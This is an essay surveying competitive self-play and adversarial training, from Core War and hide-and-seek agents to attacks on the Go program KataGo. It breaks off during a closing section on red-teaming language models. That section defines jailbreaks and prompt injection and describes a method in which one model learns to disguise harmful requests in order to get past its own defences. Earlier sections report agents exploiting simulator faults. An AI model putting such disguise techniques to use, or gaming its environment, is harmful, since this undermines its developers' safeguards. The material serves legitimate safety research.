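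The second experiment ran for several rounds from each of 96 human-written starting warriors. Winners from earlier rounds stayed in the game unchanged. In the full version each new warrior faced all of them, and in other versions it faced only the most recent one or few. The researchers then tested the winners one at a time against 317 human-written warriors and recorded the share each one beat or tied, which they call its generality. Average generality rose over successive rounds.

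Generality rose even when each warrior faced only the previous winner, so a long history of opponents was not necessary. One reason may be that every search started from all the earlier winners, which allowed old skills to persist.

Extending the history from one previous winner to ten reduced cycling. The number of groups of three warriors with a rock-paper-scissors pattern of results fell by 77%. This agrees with what game theory suggests about replying to all past opponents, but some cycles remained.

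People wrote the 317 test opponents, which were not part of the warriors' own lineage, so the improvement goes beyond historical progress. But it isn't evidence that the warriors could withstand an opponent designed to beat them. In the 1998 robot experiments, an archive of past opponents also produced steady gains, yet newly evolved specialists could still beat the robots. Kumar and colleagues did not report a similar test of their finished warriors. In their first experiment, however, they found, for nearly every human-written warrior, a program that could beat or tie it. This suggests that few Core War programs, whether evolved or written by people, are safe from a specialist.

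### Similar behaviour from different code

The 96 runs began with different warriors, but the warriors' behaviour became more similar across runs over time. Kumar and colleagues measured behaviour by each warrior's scores against all the human-written opponents. They also compared the warriors' code, using the numbers a language model assigns to a text to represent its content. By that measure, the code remained as varied as before.

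The researchers compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated animals evolve similar traits, such as the wings of birds and bats. If many different programs come to play alike as they improve, there may be only a few good general ways of playing. This would fit the spinning-top shape that Czarnecki and colleagues proposed for games, in which the variety of strategies narrows at the highest levels of skill.

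But the convergence was weak. It did not appear in every run and became clear only when the researchers combined many runs. According to the curve they fitted, the number of rounds needed for full convergence would grow exponentially. Behaviour also changed less from round to round as a run went on, but this is partly due to the method, because each new opponent makes less difference when there are already many.

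The scores might also become more similar for less interesting reasons. Two warriors that each beat most of the test opponents must have many results in common, so some convergence follows from improvement alone. The same language model also wrote every warrior, and it may tend to produce certain ideas wherever it starts. Repeating the experiment with several unrelated models would help to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the game.

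### Survival and destruction in the same score

What the warriors became good at depends on how the experiment scored them. In a battle between N warriors that lasts T steps, N/T points are available at each step, and the warriors still running share them equally. The score of warrior i is

Fᵢ = Σ (N/T) · Aᵢ(t) / Σⱼ Aⱼ(t), summed over all steps t,

where Aᵢ(t) is 1 while warrior i is running and 0 after it has crashed. If two warriors both survive to the end, each scores 1. If one crashes the other halfway through, it scores 0.5 for the first half and 1 for the second, a total of 1.5, while the loser scores 0.5. A warrior that crashes its opponent almost at once scores nearly 2. The rule therefore pays for survival, but it pays up to twice as much for survival after destroying the opponent.

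The test of generality is easier to pass because it also counts ties as successes. A warrior that never attacked, but that no opponent could crash, would beat or tie every opponent and so have perfect generality. A rise in generality could therefore come from better defence, better attack or both.

The published details point to both. The programs that scored best tended to start many processes, which is largely a defensive strength because an opponent has to stop them all. Yet Spiral Bomber Optimized v22, one of the two evolved warriors that Kumar and colleagues present in detail, beat 80.1% of the human-written warriors and tied only another 4.4%, so it outlasted most of its opponents rather than just surviving to the end. The researchers chose it as an example of a strong warrior, so it is not typical.

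The same improvement therefore counts as both robustness, because the warrior copes better with unfamiliar opponents, and escalation, because it destroys them more effectively. Experimenters could separate the two by measuring how long a warrior survives and how many opponents it crashes, or by changing the score so that a survivor gains nothing when others crash. Changing the score would not eliminate attacks, since crashing an opponent also stops it from attacking.

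The rules of the simulated computer matter as much as the score in determining which attacks evolve. Tierra's programs cannot overwrite one another, and they evolved to exploit each other's code and processor time. Ray added this protection partly because programs in games like Core War destroy each other on contact. Core War has no such protection, and its successful programs overwrite their opponents, which Tierra's programs could never have evolved to do, however strong the competition.

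Competition also led the model's programs to exploit the simulator itself, and Kumar and colleagues had to modify it to handle edge cases such as numbers that grew exponentially. The programs could not affect anything outside the simulation, because Redcode runs only on an artificial machine. Ray had confined Tierra's programs in the same way because he worried that code evolving on a real computer might turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate.

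Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, a web article about the project, suggests that such simulations could help people anticipate arms races between AI systems in areas such as cybersecurity, and test systems before release. Clark goes further and expects the world to look "a lot like Core War", with millions of AI agents improving under competitive pressure.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about that future. First, a Core War program attacks and defends with the same code in the same memory, whereas someone protecting a real network can usually fix a weakness without crashing the attacker's computer. Better defence on a real network therefore need not produce a better weapon. Second, only the warriors evolved, although Clark's headline describes the work as evolving language models. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether competition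 would make a model more aggressive or deceptive.

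## Skills and exploits that emerge from competitive self-play

In self-play, the learner itself changes, unlike the language model that wrote the warriors in the Core War experiments. Self-play also helps to prevent disengagement in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for good results. An agent wins about half its games against a copy of itself, so a small improvement changes the results. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) points out that opponents of similar strength provide the right level of difficulty for both weak and strong agents. Self-play therefore produces a curriculum, a series of gradually harder tasks, without anyone having to design it.

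*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) traces self-play to Arthur Samuel's 1959 work on a checkers program and to Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon in the 1990s. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo began by imitating human games and then improved by playing itself. Its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi from self-play alone. In all these games, winning is exactly what the developers want. Later experiments used simulated physical worlds, where an agent can win in ways that nobody intended.

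### Simulated wrestlers

Bansal and colleagues built four contests for pairs of agents with human-like or four-legged bodies. In sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. In another, one agent tries to kick a ball past a goalkeeper. The winner usually gained 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. Because untrained agents could not stand, the researchers also rewarded basic movement, but they phased out that reward after the first 10–15% of training.

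The agents learned skills they were not directly rewarded for. A blocker raised its arm to stop its opponent, which learned to duck under it. One wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly from side to side to fool the goalkeeper. When the researchers kept the movement rewards throughout training, the agents did worse. Some kickers, for example, carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, and a properly trained goalkeeper easily stopped them.

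Some of this skill was useful outside the contest. The researchers put a human-like sumo wrestler in a simulated wind with no opponent and compared it with an agent trained alone to walk. In the weakest wind, the wrestler stayed up for an average of 372 time steps and the walker for 179. In the strongest, the wrestler averaged 123 and the walker 95. But sumo largely trains an agent to stay upright while being pushed, so the difference may come more from the task than from having an opponent.

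The choice of training opponents strongly affected results. Human-like wrestlers that trained only against the latest version of their opponent won 25% of their matches against wrestlers trained in other ways. Those that trained against random versions from the more recent half of training won 63%. Those that trained against random versions from the whole history won only 35%, perhaps because the earliest versions fell over by themselves and their opponents learned nothing from them. Four-legged wrestlers, which are harder to topple, did best when trained against the whole history.

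After very long training, agents also overfitted to their own opponent and did badly against agents trained with a different random seed. Training three agents together, with each facing the others and their past versions, improved the humanoid wrestlers but made little difference to the four-legged ones.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, so hiders had time to prepare. After that, hiders earned 1 point at each step if none of them was visible to the seekers and lost 1 otherwise, while seekers got the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching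 the objects.

Six stages followed:

1. Seekers chased hiders, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters by moving boxes together or against walls and locking them.
3. After another 75 million games, seekers used ramps to jump into the shelters.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers moved a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto it and rode it to the shelter.
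6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. In a test of scale, the standard set-up reached that stage after 132 million games and 34 hours of training, while runs that learned from much smaller batches of experience never did. All six stages appeared when the walls, boxes and starting positions varied from game to game, but only two appeared when the researchers removed the walls and fixed everything else.

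The fifth stage, which the researchers call box surfing, depends on a quirk of the simulator. An agent can move itself even when it isn't touching the ground, so if it stands on a box and holds it, the box moves too. Packt Hub, a technology news site, describes other exploits, in which hiders used errors in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area and seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, wrote that it had not known its simulator supported some of the agents' strategies.

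In a variant of the game, seekers scored by collecting food, and hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, and wall them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected them to build a large fort around the food. The tactic was very effective, stayed within the rules and did not rely on a fault in the game. As in Core War, a score that depended only on the outcome favoured disabling the opponent.

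Hide-and-seek is a clear case of escalation in tactics, but the agents gained less general skill than the six stages suggest. Baker and colleagues retrained them on five other tasks in the same world and compared them with agents that started from scratch or had learned by exploring. The hide-and-seek agents were slightly better on three tasks. They learned to build a shelter around a fixed object more slowly than agents that started from scratch, even though they had built shelters in hide-and-seek. Agents from the first stage were very good at keeping track of hidden boxes, but later agents had lost this skill.

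Baker and colleagues also thought that the arms race would probably not get past six stages in this world. *MatrixWorld* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that the task limits what an arms race can produce, so agents will never invent tools in a world that contains none.

### Does the opponent have to learn?

Agents might pick up such tactics through practice even if the other side doesn't adapt. Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, tested this in a small game. An attacker designs units that advance down a board of ten lanes, and four defenders try to survive. Hill trained both sides together for 500 games, then repeated the training with only one side learning, against an opponent that acted at random. The table gives the share of games in which each tactic appeared.

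| Tactic | Both sides learned | One side learned | Neither learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking on both flanks | 94.0% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Shielding one unit with another | 98.2% | 21.2% | 6.7% |
| Defenders spreading out | 92.6% | 13.2% | 0.8% |
| Defenders concentrating their fire | 81.4% | 9.3% | 0.5% |

The amount of training was the same, so extra practice does not explain the difference. Game length explains part of it for the attacker, which beat random defenders in 14 steps on average and had little time for tactics. Game length does not explain it for the defenders, whose games against a random attacker were more than twice as long as games in which both sides learned. However, a random opponent is unskilled as well as unchanging, so a skilled opponent that never adapted might have taught many of the same tactics, much as frozen parasites in Avida produced some of the complexity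 that evolving ones did.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a video game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and sees only part of the map. The game has many rock-paper-scissors relationships between strategies, so an agent trained only against its latest version may go round in circles. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, addressed this with a league of three kinds of agent:

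- Main agents were the ones that DeepMind wanted to make strong. They spent 35% of their games on self-play, 50% on all past players in the league and 15% on opponents that they could no longer beat or that had exposed their weaknesses.
- Main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents. Once they succeeded, or ran out of time, the league kept a frozen copy of them and they started again from a program that imitated human players.
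- League exploiters looked for strategies that beat every player in the league.

An exploiter could be poor at StarCraft in general and rely on a trick that any other opponent would easily stop, as long as the trick forced a main agent to fix a weakness.

Main agents met past players with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's chance of winning and p sets how heavily hard opponents are weighted. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one that it beats nine times out of ten. Basic fictitious play weights all past opponents equally, so a rare strategy that beats the agent has little effect on training. Vinyals and colleagues wanted the agent to beat every opponent, not just to have a good average win rate.

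The league had 12 learning agents and trained for 44 days, creating almost 900 players. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official online server. In smaller experiments, the researchers removed parts of the system and measured the effect in Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Main agents alone reached 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The 284-point gain corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the version without exploiters.

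A rating could hide serious weaknesses, though. Agents trained by plain self-play were rated 1,519, close to the 1,540 of agents that also played past versions. But their average win rate against the past version they found hardest to beat was 46%, compared with 71% for the other agents. The plain self-play agents were improving while forgetting how to beat strategies they had already met.

Competition alone was also not enough to produce skill. Agents that learned without any human data had a rating of 149, far below the 418 of the game's "very easy" computer opponent. Using a new kind of army well in StarCraft takes thousands of precise steps, and an agent that tries one clumsily loses. Imitating human players gave AlphaStar a range of workable strategies, which the league could then improve.

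Vinyals and colleagues give two reasons to think that the main agents became more robust. The agents improved over time against test opponents that followed particular human strategies and were not used in training, and the main exploiters had less and less success against them. The first reason is good evidence, but the second is weaker because the exploiters might not have had enough time to catch up. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of a smaller StarCraft league, takes the same results as a sign that AlphaStar's exploiters wasted computing power. The exploiters in its own league, which were given more varied starting points or opponents, remained competitive with the main agent throughout.

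Vinyals and colleagues note that AlphaStar's matches against people also do not directly measure how easily someone could exploit it under repeated play. AlphaStar played anonymously, so nobody could study it and come back with a plan.

### Self-play in traffic

The strongest evidence that self-play can produce robustness comes from driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving program for 1.6 billion km in a simulator called Gigaflow, which took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Each simulated world contained up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by the same neural network. The program never saw human driving.

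The network controlled every road user, each with its own goal and randomly chosen reward weights. Some gave traffic lights a lot of weight and others hardly any, and a few would drive against traffic. No road user could see the others' goals or weights, so the network had to learn to cope with unpredictable neighbours. This gave the training much of the variety of a league with only one learner.

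The researchers then tested the program on three standard benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without any further training. It beat the best earlier systems on all three, although each of those had been built or trained for one benchmark. The other vehicles in these tests follow various hand-written rules, so the program was driving among vehicles it had not trained with.

The driving program had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles that ran red lights. Of 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, they considered only five avoidable and the program's fault. The researchers were judging their own system, but even the rates for all collisions are low, at 1.3% in nuPlan and 0.4% in Waymax.

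In a separate long-distance test, the program drove an average of more than 3 million km between incidents. People in the United States drive about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police, but the comparison is not fair because the researchers had reduced the random disturbances in the test and set every vehicle to drive safely. Every vehicle was also a copy of the same program. The test result therefore measures how well the program drives among copies of itself, and the benchmarks are better evidence of robustness.

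Driving is also only partly a contest. Two cars may want the same gap in traffic, but both lose if they collide, and neither gains if the other crashes. None of the vehicles in the benchmarks was learning how to make the program fail, so the results show that it is robust to unfamiliar drivers who vary and are sometimes careless, but not that it is robust to hostile ones.

The benchmark scores also don't show that self-play was necessary. *CaRL* (2025) reports a nuPlan score of 93.1, close to Gigaflow's 93.8, for a program that learned from a thousandth as much simulated experience with about the same computing power. The paper describes self-play as a complement to its own method, useful mainly for handling varied traffic.

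Later work is less encouraging about self-play alone. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used a similar approach but did not match Gigaflow's performance. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) warns that when one model controls all the vehicles, it often adapts too closely to its own behavior. According to *TerraZero* (2026), some researchers now limit this by keeping the learner close to a reference model or to recorded human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also adds a small amount of human data.

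### Language models that play themselves

Self-play can also train language models. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a model plays both sides of simple turn-based games and gets a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. As *Stratagem* (2026) explains, one side of a game may have a built-in advantage, so SPIRAL subtracts that side's average reward from each result. If the first player averages 0.2, that player's win counts as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2. The model therefore gets less credit for winning from the easier side.

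*SPIRAL* aimed to improve reasoning in general, and it reports gains that transferred beyond the games for several kinds of model. As a control for extra training, some models practised against a fixed opponent. They failed to develop the same reasoning, while models in self-play kept improving, so practice at the games was not enough. This does not show that competition itself was needed, because self-play also adjusts the difficulty as the model improves, and a well-chosen series of harder puzzles might have the same effect.

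Programming suits self-play because automatic tests can decide which side won. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one side plants a bug in working software and the other tries to repair it. When a repair fails, the damaged code becomes a new, harder problem. The method stops after one such round because further failures would probably repeat existing bugs.

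Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, trained one model both to create bugs and to fix them, then tested it on bugs from several sources. Under ordinary self-play, the model drifted towards creating bugs that were hard to fix but unlike the mistakes programmers make. It got better at fixing artificial bugs but worse at fixing those in code written by people, a decline that testing only on bugs like its own would have missed.

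Choi and colleagues reduced the problem by rewarding bugs that resembled a small set of reference examples and including those examples in the repair training. This raised the average success rate by 7.0 percentage points, or 24%, over ordinary self-play, which implies a rise from about 29% to 36%. Some of that gain may come simply from practising on the reference bugs. The method resembles the use of human data in AlphaStar and the later driving programs, where researchers also used outside examples to keep the learner from adapting only to itself.

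### Strength against oneself

Self-play quickly reinforces any behaviour that wins under the rules, which may be a skill, an exploit of a simulator fault or a way to disable the opponent. It reveals little about weaknesses that the learner never exploits in itself. If neither copy of the learner tries a certain attack, neither learns to defend against it, and their games look the same as if both could defend against it perfectly.

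The obvious way to test robustness is to train a new attacker, but a failed attack can be as hard to interpret as it was in the robot experiments. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes an attacker that learned to beat an early version of an AlphaZero-style chess program but not the later ones. The researchers suspected that the attacker never won a first game against the later versions and so had no win to learn from. Attacks on Go programs have been much more successful.

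## Tests of superhuman Go programs against newly trained attackers

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give several reasons to expect a strong Go program to be hard to exploit. The best programs play far better than any human, so they should not be vulnerable for lack of general ability. An attacker can only make legal moves, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can alter any pixel. Go is also a zero-sum game, so the program is trained to resist its opponent. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) adds that these programs look ahead with a search method that would play perfectly given unlimited time.

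### Training an attacker against a frozen program

An adversarial policy is a strategy that makes a particular opponent play badly, whether or not it plays well against others. In 2019, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained such policies against simulated humanoids that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. Those humanoids performed below human level, so it remained unclear whether a much more capable system would have the same problem.

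In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attackers against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned mainly by self-play, as AlphaZero did. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. KataGo plays better with more search steps per move. The version they attacked was about as strong as a top-100 European player without search, and with 4,096 steps per move it was much stronger than any human.

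The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore had to be able to run that network on any position, but they did not need to see its weights.

An untrained attacker almost always loses to KataGo, so it might have had nothing to learn from, as may have happened in the failed chess attacks. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues trained the attacker to win and also to predict details such as who would own each point at the end, so it could learn even from lost games. They started it against an early version of KataGo without search and moved it to stronger opponents as it began to win.

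Training the first attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

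Another attacker, trained against this patched version, found a completely different strategy. Using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original program at 4,096 search steps per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million steps per move, which would take over an hour on a high-end home computer.

This attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that such cycles become rarer as players get stronger, but this one includes both a superhuman program and a player that beginners can beat. None of the board-game players they tested had trained to exploit a particular opponent.

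### The surrounded ring

Stones of the same colour on neighbouring points form a group. A player captures a group by occupying all the empty points next to it.

The attacker begins with a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a connected ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few empty points left next to it. Human players easily learn this defense, but KataGo plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the ring and wins. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is over 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

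One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, this researcher won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

The attacker also beat other programs without further training, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People have beaten several more programs by playing the attack themselves. Separate teams trained these programs, but they used similar methods, and the programs had the same weakness. Shared errors of this kind would weaken Drexler's proposal.

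### Practising on known attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for the equivalent of about 1,155 more days on one V100 graphics processor. It won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

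Tseng and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, followed this defence for another year. An updated ring attacker beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 search steps. They also found a new weakness, exploited by what they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops KataGo from taking one back. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 steps but did less well against deeper search.

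KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training in February 2024. By May, the updated ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older ring attacker for another 293 GPU-days. It learned a variation of the attack, with a larger, longer ring, and won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 steps.

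### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next tried iterated adversarial training, in which attacker and defender take turns to improve. Starting from the original KataGo network and ring attacker, they repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train the defender, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, so that it did not forget how to play ordinary Go.
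2. Freeze the defender and train the attacker to beat it.

Each defender won more than 95% of games at 256 search steps against the attacker it had trained against. It also beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, probably in part because its training data still included those games. The defenders did not cycle, and the final one made what Simione and Nolfi call historical progress.

To test for global progress, the researchers trained a new attacker against the final defender. It started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet discovered the ring attack, and never played the defenders from the first eight rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 steps. A second new attacker, which started from the finished ring attacker, won 91%.

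The table compares these results with the other attacks. Training compute includes everything that went into earlier versions of the attacker or its target.

| Attacker | Target | Search steps per move by target | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as share of target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ring attacker | KataGo, June 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Larger-ring attacker | KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
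| New attacker | Final defender | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New attacker | Final defender | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Second new attacker | Final defender | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |
| Ninth-round attacker | Final defender | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

The original ring attacker's share is lower here than in the earlier paper because Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

Training the new attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, about a fifth of the roughly 6,600 used to make KataGo more robust. The larger figure includes training the attackers KataGo practised against. The new attacker used only 5% of the defender's total compute, but that comparison makes the defence look weaker than it was, because most of the total went to KataGo's original training, which was not meant to stop attacks.

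### How much harder the defence made an attack

The defence did little to protect KataGo when the program searched only briefly. After 500 GPU-days of training, the new attacker was winning over 60% of games against KataGo at 256 steps of search. The original attacker had taken longer to learn to beat the undefended program.

Deeper search made a much bigger difference. The new attacker needed slightly more than four times as much compute to reach 1,024 steps as to reach 256, and its progress then levelled off. At 4,096 steps it won only 4% of games, whereas the original attacker had won 97% against undefended KataGo after 2,223 GPU-days.

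However, it's hard to know whether more training would have helped. The original attacker had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked against deep search. The final defender could still lose when searching deeply. The attacker from the ninth round beat it in 59% of games at 4,096 steps and 42% at 65,536. That attacker's training took 7,337 GPU-days over all the rounds, more than three times as much as the original attacker's. It had also practised against all the earlier defenders, which an outsider might not be able to do.

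With the defence, a successful attack on deep search therefore took several times more compute but was still possible. The defender also became slightly weaker at ordinary Go. The original KataGo beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 steps, although both were still far better than any human.

### Changing the network

KataGo's developer had suggested that the ring attack worked because of KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that, with 32,768 search steps, the program was about as strong as the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

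An attacker adapted to the new transformer program won 78% of games against it at 65,536 steps, while the original ring attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5% at 512 steps. The program also became more vulnerable to the ring attack as its ordinary play improved.

This is good evidence that convolutional networks are not the only cause, but it does not show that attacking a transformer program takes little compute. The adapted attacker had received more than four times as much training as its target, mostly before it first played that target. The adaptation alone took 409 GPU-days, while training the transformer program took 563.

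Combining the two designs may help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a network with both convolutional and transformer layers on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. The ring attack's success rate was 24% against this network and 70% against a purely convolutional one. But the test used existing games rather than a newly trained attacker, and the original KataGo defence had also done well against known attacks.

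### Why the blind spot survives

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that only plays a copy of itself, which evaluates positions the same way, is unlikely to explore strange positions. It may settle on a way of evaluating groups that works in almost all of its own games but fails for rings.

Self-play is probably not the whole cause, because Ju and colleagues trained their 19 × 19 networks on a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one was still vulnerable. Human experts may rarely create these rings either, in which case the underlying problem would be a lack of examples in the training games, whatever their source.

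A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by Tseng and colleagues, suggested that some attacks delay the damage until it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect. This explanation fits the gift attack and the first new attack on the final defender, since deeper search made both much less effective, but it fits less well with the ring attacks that still worked at 65,536 search steps.

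The defender saw a great many rings over nine rounds of practice, so a lack of examples cannot explain why the practice failed. All nine attackers used the ring attack, varying the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it. These variations are minor to a person, and anyone who can stop one can probably stop them all, but the defender had to learn many of them separately.

The nine attackers that the defender faced over nine rounds offered limited variety, because each continued training from the one before and so was unlikely to find a different kind of weakness. In AlphaStar's league, by contrast, exploiters regularly restarted from a program that imitated human players. Training against a narrow range of opponents can make a program very good at beating them and others much like them, while leaving it vulnerable to a slightly different attack. More rounds would not necessarily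 solve this if the attackers remained so similar.

Tseng and colleagues still think that training against enough different attacks might make a Go program fully robust. They suggest methods that maintain a varied population, such as policy-space response oracles, or defences that keep learning while an attacker looks for weaknesses. The main obstacle is that finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them. The researchers therefore cut some rounds short before the attacker had become strong, which gave the next defender less to learn from. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less compute and searches for situations that make an agent fail without training an attacker.

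The contest increased the resources both sides needed, but it could not produce more harmful kinds of attack because the attackers could only place stones or pass.

### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has continued to improve at ordinary Go. It has added several larger networks and, recently, networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes the transformer networks as significantly stronger in its note *Transformers are here*. The experiment with a vision transformer gives little reason to expect that switching to transformers will by itself stop the ring attack. In an interview with Go Magic, KataGo's creator, David Wu, still listed circular groups among the things that are difficult for Go programs.

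In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, as 권 (2026) reports in the Korean newspaper article *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not think during Shin's turns. The result therefore does not mean that people have caught up with the program. Shin won the second game by protecting his early lead, not by setting a trap like the ring attack.

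No one seems to have published a test of the newest KataGo networks against an attacker trained to beat them. The ratings on KataGo's website come only from games between KataGo networks. If all these networks misjudge the same rings of stones, and none of them exploits the mistake, the ratings will keep rising without reflecting it.

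## Language models trained as attacker and defender

Attacks on Go programs come mostly from researchers, but a company that releases a language model can expect the public to attack it too. Developers therefore use red teaming to find the model's faults first, mainly by testing two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, such as helping with fraud. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the model reads while working for a user, such as a web page, so that the model obeys the attacker instead of the user.

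### Finding faults and patching them

People still do some of the searching for jailbreaks by hand. Gray Swan is offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Researchers have also automated the search, sometimes by training one language model to attack another.

In the older approach, developers collect attacks that work on a fixed model, train the model to resist them, and repeat the process with the new version. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this keeps the defender always behind, while the attacker specialises in faults that developers have already fixed. The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go followed much the same pattern.

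Training on more attacks does not necessarily make a model harder to attack. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more prompt injections left AI agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over. Attackers that adapt to a published defence generally get past it much more often than attackers did in its original tests.

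### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, trains attacker and defender at the same time, using a single model for both. Each round has five steps:

1. The model receives a seed prompt, which is harmful half the time and benign the other half. One harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files, and its benign counterpart asks for one that reads public government files.
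2. As attacker, the model rewrites the seed without changing its intent. It disguises a harmful request or makes a benign one look suspicious.
3. As defender, it answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the seed.
4. A separate model, the judge, decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model for both roles.

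In each role, the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. The other role never sees this reasoning, so the attacker can plan a disguise without revealing it to the defender. The defender also gets some seeds unchanged, so it keeps practising on undisguised requests.

The defender gains h points for a harmless answer and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses f for doing the opposite. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's.

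| Defender's answer | Harmful prompt | Benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | h + f | h − f |
| Harmless answer | h − f | h + f |
| Harmful answer | −h − f | −h + f |

If every prompt were harmful, the defender could get the highest score by refusing everything. With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, that strategy averages only h, while a defender that tells them apart gets h + f. The attacker must also keep each seed's intent, and it gets a separate reward for doing so. Otherwise it could turn every benign seed into a harmful request, and refusing everything would again get the defender the highest score.

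### What joint training added

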